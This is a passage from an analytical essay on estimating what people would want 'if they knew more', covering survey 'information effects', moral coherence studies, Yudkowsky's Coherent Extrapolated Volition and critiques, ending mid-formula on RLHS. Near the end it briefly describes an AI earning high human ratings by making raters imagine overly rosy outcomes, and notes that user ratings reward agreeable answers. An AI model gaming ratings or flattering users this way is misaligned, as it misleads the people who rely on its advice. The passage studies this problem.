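Here yᵢ is the chance that person i supports the policy, Kᵢ is the person's quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dᵢ is a demographic trait. Real models include many traits. The number b measures how much opinion differs between the lowest and highest scorers, and d lets that difference vary from one group to another. Next, the researcher gives everyone a perfect score by setting K to 1:

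yᵢ* = a + b + (c + d)·Dᵢ

The average of y* is her estimate of informed opinion. The information effect is the gap between this estimate and actual opinion. Researchers usually fit a logit or probit version of the equation, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

Suppose a survey asks about the death penalty, and D is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else. All the numbers in this example are invented. In percentage points, a is 70, b is −10, c is −20 and d is −5.

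| Group | Share of the public | Support now | Support with K set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, low score | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| No degree, high score | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Degree, low score | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Degree, high score | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Overall support falls from 55.5% to 50%, so the information effect is 5.5 points.

The researcher infers what low scorers would think if they knew more from what high scorers with the same education already think, without observing anyone learn. This inference is reliable only if the two groups don't differ in anything else that affects their opinion. Suppose that everyone in this invented country who thinks murderers deserve to die supports the death penalty, that nobody else does, and that no fact would change anyone's mind. If that moral view is more common among low scorers, the researcher will get exactly the same table and report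 an effect of 5.5 points, when the true effect is zero. Her estimate replaces the low scorers' values with those of the high scorers instead of correcting factual errors.

She could also hold people's values fixed. But political values often rest partly on factual beliefs, so holding those values fixed may preserve factual errors. Her choice of what to hold fixed is therefore part of the sorting rule S, even though she never marks any single belief "replace" or "keep".

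### Estimates for voters and for policies

Larry Bartels estimated how people would have voted if fully informed in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. *The Irrational Electorate* reports that their actual choices fell about halfway between these fully informed votes and coin flips. Many of the errors canceled out across the electorate, but the popular vote still differed from the fully informed result by an average of three percentage points. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Political Knowledge* (2024), incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. The estimates relied on interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, rather than on a quiz, so each interviewer decided what counted as knowledge.

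The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk studied the same elections and found that about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched their preferences. They took each voter's party, policy positions and opinion of the candidates' performance as given. Bartels objects that these may all contain errors too. He is right, but correcting a voter's policy positions may overwrite her values. The two research teams used different rules for which beliefs could count as errors, and voters looked more competent when the researchers took more of their beliefs as given.

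Scott Althaus applied the method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), using the American National Election Studies surveys from 1988 and 1992. He extended the work in his 2003 book. Across the book's questions, surveyed opinion differed from fully informed opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Caplan reports some of the larger shifts in *Systematically Biased Beliefs*, a chapter of his 2007 book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*.

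| Position | Surveyed support | Estimated informed support |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the free market over strong government | 38% | 53% |
| Reduce the deficit | 31% | 52% |
| Abortion on demand | 46% | 56% |

The estimated informed public also favored a more active foreign policy but was slightly more reluctant to use military force. No American party would have designed a test to produce all of these results, which counts against any suspicion that Althaus rigged it. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who found it odd that the informed public wants fewer government services but more taxation. This objection is weak by itself, because people who want to reduce the deficit could sensibly want both.

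Althaus took the facts that counted as knowledge from quizzes written by political scientists. Ahlstrom-Vij treats a 20-item list by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter as typical. Respondents have to identify figures such as Dan Quayle, Nelson Mandela and the Chief Justice. They also have to say which party holds more seats in the Senate, which party favors defense spending more, how long a senator's term is, and what majority can override a president's veto.

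### Economists as the informed public

Caplan, an economist, measured knowledge by whether someone had a doctorate in economics instead of by a quiz score. He used a 1996 survey in which the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard asked 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists 37 questions. Many were about whether something, such as spending on foreign aid, was a major reason the economy was not doing better. Caplan then estimated what the average person would believe if they had a doctorate in economics but the same income, job security, race, gender, age, ideology and party. He concluded that self-interest and ideology explain at most 20% of the gap between economists' beliefs and the public's, and attributed the rest to the economists' greater knowledge.

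Caplan's conclusion is convincing on foreign aid. The public greatly overestimates how much of the budget goes to it, and anyone can look up the correct figure. The answers to other questions depend more on values. One was whether the economy suffers because people place too little value on hard work. Economists considered this a relatively serious problem, and Caplan suggests that they were thinking of gross domestic product, which doesn't count leisure. A parent who thinks a good economy leaves people time for their children could know everything the economists know and still answer differently.

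Caplan replies that skeptics need to say what bias economists have, since the two obvious candidates explain so little. This is a fair answer to general distrust of economists. But the 80% he attributes to knowledge is only what remains after his controls, so it would also include any values that students bring to economics or pick up while studying it, unless his questions about ideology and party detect them.

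Unstated assumptions can also look like ignorance. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, by Sapienza and Zingales, compared economists' and the public's answers to 19 questions, which differed by an average of 35 percentage points, according to the Richmond Fed. For example, economists overwhelmingly prefer a carbon tax to fuel-economy standards for cars, but they tend to assume that the government would return the revenue to taxpayers, which much of the public doubts. An idealizer who treated the public's answer as an economic error would be overruling the public's judgment about what politicians would do with the money.

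### Who writes the quiz

In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (2006), the political scientist Arthur Lupia argues that researchers who write these quizzes mistake their own outlook for a standard of competence, which he calls elitism. He argues that the questions reflect a worldview shared by academics, journalists and political insiders but few other people, and that hardly anyone has shown how knowing the answers helps a voter choose well. A woman who can't name the Chief Justice may follow her party and vote exactly as she would if she knew the name.

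An estimate of informed opinion on Brexit shows what is at stake. Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2019 survey in which people marked statements about British politics true or false. He counted respondents as fully informed if they were right about these four:

- candidates for parliament must pay a deposit;
- the Liberal Democrats favor proportional representation;
- members of parliament (MPs) from different parties sit on parliamentary committees;
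- there are about 100 MPs (this one is false).

Holding gender, age, income, ethnicity and education constant, he estimated that support for remaining in the European Union would rise from 52.0% to 56.3% if everyone were fully informed. When he removed 431 unusual respondents and refitted the model, the figure was 58.6%. None of the four statements is about the European Union.

Ahlstrom-Vij answers that Lupia confuses testing people with educating them. A symptom can help a doctor diagnose a disease without being necessary or sufficient for it. Likewise, people who follow politics tend to know roughly how many MPs there are, so asking for the number helps to identify them even if it is useless to a voter. Caplan made a similar point more bluntly on the economics site Econlib (2009), writing that every serious researcher had long known that voters could be competent without knowing the answers.

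This is a good defense of the quiz as a way to find knowledgeable people, but it is less helpful to an idealizer. If the four statements only indicate broader knowledge, she doesn't know which beliefs about the European Union separate high scorers from low scorers, or whether those beliefs are factual. She therefore can't tell a Leave voter which beliefs she corrected, so she can't defend the corrections.

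Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that political knowledge is a resource, so a sound test should find more of it among privileged people, and these tests do. But a quiz that privileged people wrote about their own interests would produce the same pattern, so we can't use this pattern to decide whether Lupia is right.

He considers the objection that the quizzes leave out knowledge such as what it is like to go hungry for days. He replies that the model holds income and ethnicity fixed, so people keep whatever their circumstances have taught them. This preserves what poor respondents know, but it doesn't correct rich respondents' ignorance of hunger, because the researcher corrects only the ignorance that her quiz measures. An anti-poverty campaigner might well write a quiz that measures ignorance of hunger.

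Low scores on knowledge quizzes don't always show ignorance. In *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, Lupia and Prior quizzed more than 1,200 Americans. They paid some people for correct answers and gave others more time, and both groups scored higher than people who took the quiz under the usual conditions. So when a researcher sets the knowledge score K to 1, she may partly be simulating the effect of more effort on the quiz as well as more knowledge.

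Lupia faces the sorting problem too. He would call a voter competent if she reaches the conclusion she would have reached with the best available information, but someone has to decide which information is best.

### Checking one quiz against another

Researchers can test for a slanted quiz by repeating the estimate with different questions. On Brexit, a Leave voter might ask whether European law took precedence over British law, while a Remain voter might ask how much of Britain's trade was with the rest of the European Union. Each could accept the other's question as factual. If the estimate of informed opinion were the same with either side's questions, or with both sets combined, neither side could blame the result on the choice of questions.

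There is some evidence that different knowledge questions would often give similar results. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others, and that five questions identify well-informed people about as well as a longer list. Researchers have also found information effects in several countries with different surveys. Informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. Other results are less stable. In a later model of US presidential elections that also allowed knowledge to affect turnout, most of the changed votes canceled out.

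Even when quizzes agree about who is well informed, they can miss errors that matter, because people who score well are often wrong about facts that embarrass their own side. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels reports that such mistakes are often most common among people who do well on general political questions. An idealizer who wanted to correct beliefs about inflation would therefore have to ask about inflation rather than Senate terms, and also about facts that are just as awkward for the other party.

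### When the value comes first

These methods assume that people work out their policies from their values and the facts. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto studied whether people also adjust their beliefs about the facts to suit their values. Their paper *What Dilemma?* (2013) describes a survey about capital punishment, harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and teaching students about condoms. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, 1,567 people took part through a website. They rated how wrong each practice was, including whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims, and then estimated its costs and benefits.

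On all four issues, people who thought a practice wrong in itself also tended to think that it worked badly and had serious drawbacks. Those who thought condom education wrong even if it prevented disease were more likely to believe that condoms don't prevent disease. The same thing happened with an imaginary dilemma about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people. Participants who thought it wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley.

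A survey can't show whether the moral view or the factual belief came first, so the two psychologists also ran an experiment. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe it in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Each participant read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is right in itself or that it is wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other drawback or benefit. Participants' moral views moved toward the essay they had read, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. Those who read that executions are wrong became more likely to think that innocent people are executed and less likely to think that the death penalty prevents crime.

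The experiment is good evidence that a moral view can change a factual belief, but it doesn't show that the readers were unreasonable. An essay about justice might have reminded some of them of real miscarriages of justice they had forgotten. A doctoral thesis, *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, argues that psychologists should call a belief biased only if it departs from a clearly stated standard. Some people also reject the standard that an idealizer would apply. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people accepted moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence did not support, such as the belief that a friend accused of a crime is innocent.

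Suppose that Carl and Dana both support the death penalty and both believe that it deters murder. Carl supports it because he thinks it saves lives. Dana supports it because she thinks murderers deserve to die, and she came to believe in deterrence because it suited her view. If an idealizer replaced the belief in deterrence, Carl would change his mind about the policy and Dana would not. A pollster would record the same answers from both. If they also had the same quiz scores and demographics, the equation would predict the same informed opinion for both.

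The idealizer could ask each of them the survey question of whether executions would be right even if they deterred nobody. That is much better than guessing, but people don't always know why they hold a position. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, voters' views on privatizing Social Security came to match their choice of candidate. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that few had changed their vote over the issue. As Bartels describes it, most had learned their candidate's view and adopted it.

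The idealizer may have fitted her own factual beliefs to her values too. If she opposes the death penalty, she is probably quicker to believe that it fails to deter crime, and she may list Dana's belief as an error on evidence that a supporter would reject. Being well informed may not prevent this. Liu and Ditto found that people with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed were more likely to fit their factual beliefs to their moral views.

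### Correcting the belief and watching the attitude

If values often produce factual beliefs, correcting those beliefs should often leave people's attitudes unchanged. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found this in two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, some participants read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, and others read a version that included FBI figures showing a long decline. In the other, participants saw a correction of a claim Trump had made about jobs in Michigan and Ohio during a debate. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even when the article quoted his campaign chairman attacking the FBI's figures, but they had no measurable effect on opinions of Trump. Later experiments on fact-checking have found tiny effects on attitudes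 at best.

These results fit Dana's case, but they are weak evidence that values produced the beliefs, because voters, like the father who refuses the vaccine, can have several other reasons for their choice. Opinion about a single policy is a fairer test because it depends on fewer beliefs.

*What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?* (Miske, Schweitzer and Horne, 2019) reports such a test with 405 Americans. One group read statistics against common reasons for supporting the death penalty. The other read arguments that those reasons conflict with widely held beliefs, such as that money shouldn't decide whether someone lives or dies. Afterward, the statistics group supported the death penalty less than the other group did and was less likely to believe that it deters crime or saves money. The groups differed less on whether murderers deserve to die.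 Beliefs about cost predicted overall support better than the desire for retribution did, which surprised the researchers.

This suggests that many people are like Carl, whose support depends on the facts. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had included a group that read nothing about the death penalty. The statistics came from the Death Penalty Information Center, which has publicly challenged the belief that executions deter crime. Participants read that 88% of experts reject deterrence and that the studies supporting it are fundamentally flawed. Flawed studies leave the question open, so a supporter of the death penalty would probably have written a more cautious correction. Carl might then have kept some of his support.

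The choice of topic also affects the result. Liang, Liu and Lu (2019), in *Variability of Death Penalty Attitude in China*, gave students essays on different aspects of capital punishment. An essay on wrongful convictions reduced overall support for the death penalty. Essays on deterrence and on international trends increased support when the researchers asked about specific crimes. The effect on these students depended on which information they received, whereas Marshall expected information to turn people against the death penalty.

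He was closer to the truth about retribution. Liang and colleagues found that students who believed in it were less likely to change their minds, whichever essay they read. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could disagree about the evidence on deterrence and still agree on what someone like Dana would want, because she would want executions even if they deterred nobody.

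## Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should act on an estimate of what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. He wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would act only where the wishes of these improved people largely agree, hence the name coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A political scientist who misjudges what informed citizens would want publishes a wrong percentage, but a powerful AI that acted on the same mistake about everyone alive could do far more damage.

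The proposal depends heavily on the phrase "knew more". When a reader asked whether the AI might do better to follow the few people with the wisest vision, Yudkowsky replied that it would first have to know what "wiser" means. He used a made-up word to show the danger of circularity: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." But the AI could ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. That avoids the circularity only if "knew more" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's idealized values, as Wright's independence condition would require.

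### Fred and the two boxes

A man named Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B. He gives four reasons why handing over box A would not really help:

- Fred would be disappointed when he opened it.
- He would look back and wish he had chosen box B.
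- He wanted the box with the diamond, and chose A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

The case is easy because Fred's aim doesn't depend on his guess. He wants the diamond both before and after learning the truth, and his guess is a mistake by the standard of that aim. Anyone can check the guess by opening the boxes, so even an idealizer who despised jewelry would classify it as an error.

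In harder cases the four reasons can conflict. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would remove his disappointment and regret, but he still wouldn't have the diamond. So an idealizer who relies on how people feel afterward has to explain why using the drug would be cheating, probably by saying that Fred wanted a diamond.

Knowing what Fred wants also doesn't settle what to do about it. Yudkowsky lists several possibilities, including telling Fred, giving him box B, secretly moving the diamond to box A, and letting him learn from his mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the same question about a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. It leaves open whether an AI should help him get what he wants now or act on what he would want if he knew better. Identifying his factual errors is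 no harder than identifying Fred's, but it is difficult to decide whether the AI may overrule him.

Yudkowsky thinks a human friend usually may not override Fred's choice on the grounds that Fred would choose differently if he knew more. If Fred has heard the friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky holds a superintelligence to a different rule. He thought giving Fred a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it anyway would be little better than shooting him.

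### A Fred who will not consider being wrong

Yudkowsky then imagines a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong about this sort of thing. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled, meaning that his wishes contradict each other, like those of someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

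An idealizer can recognize muddle without knowing where the diamond is, because she only needs to know how Fred would react to an empty box. The idea is therefore useful for beliefs that nobody can check. Ruth, the Jehovah's Witness who refused blood, may be as certain of God as Fred is of box A. Suppose she is asked what she would want if she were wrong, and she answers that she would still rather have died faithful than lived by betting against God. She has considered the possibility, and her wish is clear. Another patient might admit that refusing blood would be a terrible waste if there were no God, yet forbid her doctor to consider that possibility. Her wishes conflict, and a Witness and an atheist could agree that they do.

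People might disagree about what should follow. In Yudkowsky's original rules, muddled wishes count for less, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one among 60%. He began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay. They would favor people who grew up arguing about everything over people whose religion discourages them from discussing whether it is true. He also wanted a young AI to stop guessing when people's wishes were too muddled or unpredictable, and to call a programmer or shut itself down. This is safer than giving muddled wishes less weight, because it doesn't count a person's inner conflict as support for the other side.

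### The celestial being

The essay's next example involves a whole worldview. Fred, who now lives on an imaginary group of islands, decides to murder a man named Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has rationalized the decision. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. He reaches this conclusion by treating some of the contents of Fred's mind differently from others.

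| What the AI finds | What happens to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in celestial beings | Replaced | It is a myth |
| Wish to be free of hatred | Kept | It would outlast the myth and grow stronger |
| Hatred of Steve | Reduced | Fred wishes he did not hate |
| "Steve hurts people and must be stopped" | Set aside | It is a rationalization |

The AI discards Fred's myth but keeps the wish that came with it. Yudkowsky justifies this by predicting that the wish would deepen over the years, even after Fred learned that there are no celestial beings. This resembles Brandt's test, under which a desire is rational if the person would still have it after learning the facts. If the prediction is right, the division between myth and wish comes from Fred's own psychology, and even an idealizer who thought hatred was healthy would have to report it.

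But the prediction is part of the story, and a different story would be just as believable. Suppose Fred tries not to hate only because celestial beings don't. When he learns that he will never become one, he loses interest in the ideal, and nothing is left to oppose his hatred of Steve. A real AI would have to find out which story was true of Fred, and there might be no single answer. He might keep the ideal if he heard the truth from a friend who had lost the same faith and remained kind, and drop it if he heard it from someone who laughed at him. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to leave such questions open. That is the right response, but it means the AI may have no verdict on many people whose ideals grew out of a religion.

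Reducing Fred's hatred goes beyond correcting his beliefs. The AI does it because Fred wishes he were a better person, so the justification comes from a different part of CEV. The same rule would make a man less merciful if he were ashamed of his mercy. The rule follows the person's own wishes about himself, which is in its favor, but somebody still has to decide which of those wishes express an ideal and which are a passing mood.

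Setting aside Fred's stated reason is more doubtful. He may have invented it to excuse his hatred, but that doesn't make it false, and the essay never mentions whether Steve hurts people. If he does, a calmer Fred might still want someone to stop him, though by arrest rather than murder. An idealizer who cared most about Steve's victims would have checked whether Steve hurts people before dismissing the reason.

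Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has moved from the actual person by how hard it would be to explain to them. The distance is short for the diamond, because Fred would agree at once. It is medium for his change of heart about Steve, which would seem obvious to him only after a long education. At long distance, the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible. Fred's agreement is good evidence when he only has to look in a box, but weaker evidence after years of instruction, because whoever chose the lessons helped produce it.

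### What the al-Qaeda programmers could accept

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that they would fail technically and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined exceptionally careful terrorists who had solved the technical problems but feared that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. To find safeguards, they considered what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence.

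One of them suggests telling Yudkowsky to study the Qur'an and implement what he finds there. A colleague points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice general enough for him to accept, which they could then follow themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more. They would also want him to include the whole world and to extrapolate far enough for everyone to come to Islam, as they expect would happen. Yudkowsky can accept the same advice because he expects a different result.

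To see why the agreement is possible, suppose the terrorists are 95% sure that people who knew more would become Muslims, and Yudkowsky is 95% sure that they would not. Each side would rather let the AI find out than settle for an even chance of getting its way. The two probabilities add up to 190%, so they cannot both be right, but neither side has to give up anything it values to agree.

This is some evidence that "knew more" is neutral, because a clause that both sides would choose before either knows the result was probably not rigged for one of them. The clause also does well when we ask whether someone with the opposite values would sort beliefs differently, because that person endorses the same words.

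The two sides may still mean different things by "knew more". Yudkowsky stipulates that the terrorists in his thought experiment have studied evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory, a mathematical account of how to revise beliefs and make choices in light of evidence. They therefore already share much of his standard of evidence. Ordinary members of al-Qaeda might agree to "knew more" and assume that anyone who knew more would know the Qur'an is the word of God. Yudkowsky rejects advice that the other side would never take, which excludes scripture as the standard. That test would also exclude a rule like Brandt's, which admits only public evidence, unless the terrorists already accepted such a rule.

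An analogy on Arbital has the same limitation. Two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number or with a number in between. But they can both accept an AI that weighs evidence by the laws of probability and favors simple explanations, because they agree on how experiments count as evidence. The widow's priest and an atheist disagree about what counts as evidence that prayer helps the dead, so they have no shared method for settling the question.

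Some critics see an earlier problem in the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells Yudkowsky's story as one in which fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. This goes further than Yudkowsky did, since his characters agree on a procedure, and he admits he doesn't know whether careful AI projects would have anything left to fight over.

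*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) classifies CEV as "Mistake Theory", the blogger Scott Alexander's phrase for treating disagreements as errors that better thinking would clear up. This is partly fair, since Yudkowsky lists different guesses about simple facts among the causes of disagreement and expects people's wishes to converge as they learn more. But he also allows that the AI might find nothing that humanity coherently wants, and he insists that nobody should then force it to produce an answer.

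### Once the answer is known

If both sides are 95% sure of opposite results, at least one will be badly surprised. Suppose the AI reports that everyone would end up an atheist. The terrorists could conclude that they had been wrong about God, or that the AI had used an atheist's idea of knowledge. In the second case, they would be objecting to a clause they had accepted when they thought it would favor them. Yudkowsky foresaw this and wrote, "I don't want them to discover that we'll all end up as atheists", because he wanted them to keep expecting the triumph of Islam and not be tempted to interfere.

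An agreement can have value even if it depends on nobody knowing the result. People accept elections and trials without knowing who will win, and losing doesn't entitle them to withdraw. But the loser of an election can usually check whether officials followed the rules. Nobody had spelled out how the phrase the terrorists agreed to would apply to religion, so their complaint would have some merit.

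Looking at the result in advance carries its own risks. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build an AI to carry out CEV, look at the future it plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they look, they may reject a future that is better than they can appreciate. If they refuse to look, they may miss a programming error that turns the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky compares the first danger to showing people in 1800 the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Horror is therefore poor evidence that an extrapolation has gone wrong. He suggests that one broad-minded person, a Last Judge, might look at the result and answer only yes or no.

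Yudkowsky also wants to limit how often programmers may change the definition and try again. Three attempts seem acceptable to him, and he equates them to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen attempts would give the programmers four bits, and by then they would be choosing a definition for the result it produces. The same arithmetic applies to the pediatrician. She can mark each of the father's three beliefs "replace" or "keep", which gives eight possible sorting rules and up to three bits of influence, more than enough to choose between vaccination and refusal. A limit on retries is a good safeguard because it restricts rigging without requiring anyone to know the right answer, but it cannot help if the first definition was already slanted.

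Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the Singularity Institute, credited the 2004 essay with dropping undefined terms such as "mistaken", which the institute's earlier guidelines had relied on (*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, 2005). That was too generous, because an AI cannot work out what people would want if they knew more without deciding what they are mistaken about. Yudkowsky later conceded on Arbital that even "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden". He suggested building an AI that can learn what its makers mean by their instructions, and only then telling it to carry out CEV. The choice of teacher would not matter for Fred and the boxes, but it would for Ruth, because the AI would learn what its teachers count as knowledge, and Witnesses and atheists would teach it different things.

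### Loynd's demand for a sharp line

Ricky Loynd made the most direct objection in June 2007, in a comment on the Singularity Institute's blog. It runs roughly as follows.

1. CEV requires the AI to separate a person's goals from their beliefs, so that it can keep the goals and substitute its own, more accurate beliefs.
2. Most human goals turn out to contain further beliefs and expectations.
3. If the AI keeps stripping these away, it eventually reaches biological drives, which animals have too.
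4. What people value in each other is not their drives. When someone dies, a surviving identical twin with the same genes is no replacement, because the memories, hopes and beliefs are gone.
5. So the AI will discard what matters most about people unless somebody defines precisely which beliefs it may replace.

Loynd added that simple examples don't show that such a definition is possible in general.

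The third step is unjustified because replacing false beliefs is different from removing beliefs. The father's love for his daughter involves believing that she exists, that she is his child and that she can be hurt. These beliefs are true, so a well-informed AI would leave them in place. After correction he would still have his memories, and he would have more beliefs than before. Loynd's demand for a definition is still reasonable when someone has built a life around a belief that the AI considers false.

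The objection came up again in a later discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. One participant brought up the man behind Time Cube, a website arguing that four days occur in every rotation of the Earth. The participant suggested that probably not much of him would remain without his false beliefs. Another warned against making confident predictions about a procedure that nobody knew how to specify.

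One of the participants' two main replies to Loynd was that everyone's beliefs and desires are separate to some degree, and some people's are separate enough that there is a fairly clear way to help them. Similarly, medieval monks had herbal remedies that worked to some extent, although they had no general theory of medicine.

*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning AI with people's values, makes a partial separation of this kind. It started with 59 groups of questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, kept those about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, and left out those about factual perceptions and personal identities. The distinction is based on the work of the psychologist Milton Rokeach. It is workable because it only requires sorting survey questions, not finding out what each person's answer rests on. Whether the death penalty is justified would be a value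 question by this test, even though Carl's answer depends on his belief that executions deter murder and Dana's does not.

The reply is sensible up to a point, but it is biased, because only people whose beliefs the AI rejects will look hopelessly tangled. An atheist may have built as much of her life around atheism as Ruth has around God. An AI that agrees with the atheist will never try to remove that belief, so it will never notice how much depends on it. An AI with Ruth's beliefs would have trouble with the atheist instead.

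The other reply was that the line belongs to the method of extrapolation and need not exist in the person, where Loynd had looked for it. The AI might, for example, make whatever part of a person's mind makes predictions accurate, leave everything else alone, and see what the person would then try to do. That would work for Fred without anyone labeling his thoughts as beliefs or goals. But someone must choose the method, and two equally simple methods could give Ruth different wishes. *a test for those who propose to “extract” or “extrapolate” our preferences*, from the same discussion, makes a similar point, that extrapolating is itself "conditional upon a value system".

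There may also be more than one way to divide the same person's preferences into beliefs and values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* reports Vladimir Nesov's observation that any preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function (which records how much the person values each outcome) also fit two probability functions and no utility function. A simpler example shows why this matters for idealization. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and Fred acts as if box A deserves four times as much weight as box B. He may think the diamond is four times as likely to be in A, or he may think the boxes are equally likely to hold it but care four times as much about getting it if it is in A.

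Suppose the AI finds evidence that the probability of box B is 60%. If Fred's original weighting came from his beliefs, he switches to B, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. If it came from how much he cares about each possibility, he stays with A, because 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 is still more than 0.6. Caring in this way would be odd with boxes, but the widow may well give extra weight to the possibility that her husband needs her prayers. If the AI can open the boxes, the ambiguity disappears, since Fred will take B once he sees the diamond there, whichever explanation is true. If the AI can only give odds, it has to know how much of the weighting came from belief, and an impossibility theorem about inferring values from behavior implies that Fred's choices alone will not reveal this.

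### Checking accuracy against the world

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, try to get the benefit of "knew more" without extrapolating what anyone would want. They want developers to train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of what users prefer, and to adapt it to different values only in ways that still meet these requirements. They point out that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already assumes accuracy and competence when it imagines people knowing more and thinking faster. Developers can test for both qualities today, which they cannot do for CEV's final output.

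One of their proposed tests uses forecasting scores. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that the diamond is in box B, and the AI reports a probability r. A common score penalizes it by the squared distance between r and what turns out to be the case (1 if the diamond is in B, 0 if not). The expected penalty is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

If the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, the AI's expected squared error is 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.25 if it reports 50% or 90%. The AI does best by reporting what the evidence supports, and nobody has to decide whether diamonds are worth wanting. Ratings from users would give it a different incentive, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

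Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor reflects one culture's values. They grant that they argue from within a tradition, but answer that accuracy depends on how the world is, not on what any population prefers. They are right about claims that someone can check. Checking would settle the father's belief about autism and the public's beliefs about foreign aid, even for people who agree on nothing else.

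An idealizer also needs to know what the person would want if they knew the facts, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Kazeev and Phan discuss asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false. They call this only a partial improvement, because people's existing opinions may distort their answers and because it makes accuracy depend on preferences. Asking this would be a poor way to establish facts, but it is the right way to find out which preferences depend on a fact. To help Fred, the AI needs to look in the boxes and also to know that he wants the diamond.

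The same issue arises when they propose judging advice by its results. Advice about education could be scored by a student's later earnings, her autonomy or the cohesion of her society. They answer that the user's goal determines which measure to use, and that choosing among contested goals is a legitimate value tradeoff. So someone has to know the user's values before they can score the advice, and those values may be what the idealizer was trying to discover.

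Some beliefs mix the two. Kazeev and Phan cite a United Nations estimate that roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and they give this belief as an example of a common view that AI should not endorse. Researchers can measure the harm such punishment does to children's development and mental health. But "properly" might mean "to be healthy" to one parent and "to be obedient" to another, and no forecast will show which is right. No forecast about God can be checked in time to settle Ruth's case either. Kazeev and Phan allow for different values where no external benchmark favors one side, but Ruth's belief in God is a factual claim. An AI that treats her belief as an error because it has no benchmark has adopted Brandt's rule about public evidence.

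### Asking people after they have seen the outcome

Another approach is to let people judge advice once they know how it turned out. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, noticed that a rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to imagine it, and that the AI can earn a high rating by making her imagine something too rosy. They proposed simulating what would happen if she took the advice and asking for the rating after showing her. Leaving out the details of timing, they compare two quantities:

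foresight value = the average of U(outcome, θ) over the outcomes the rater expects

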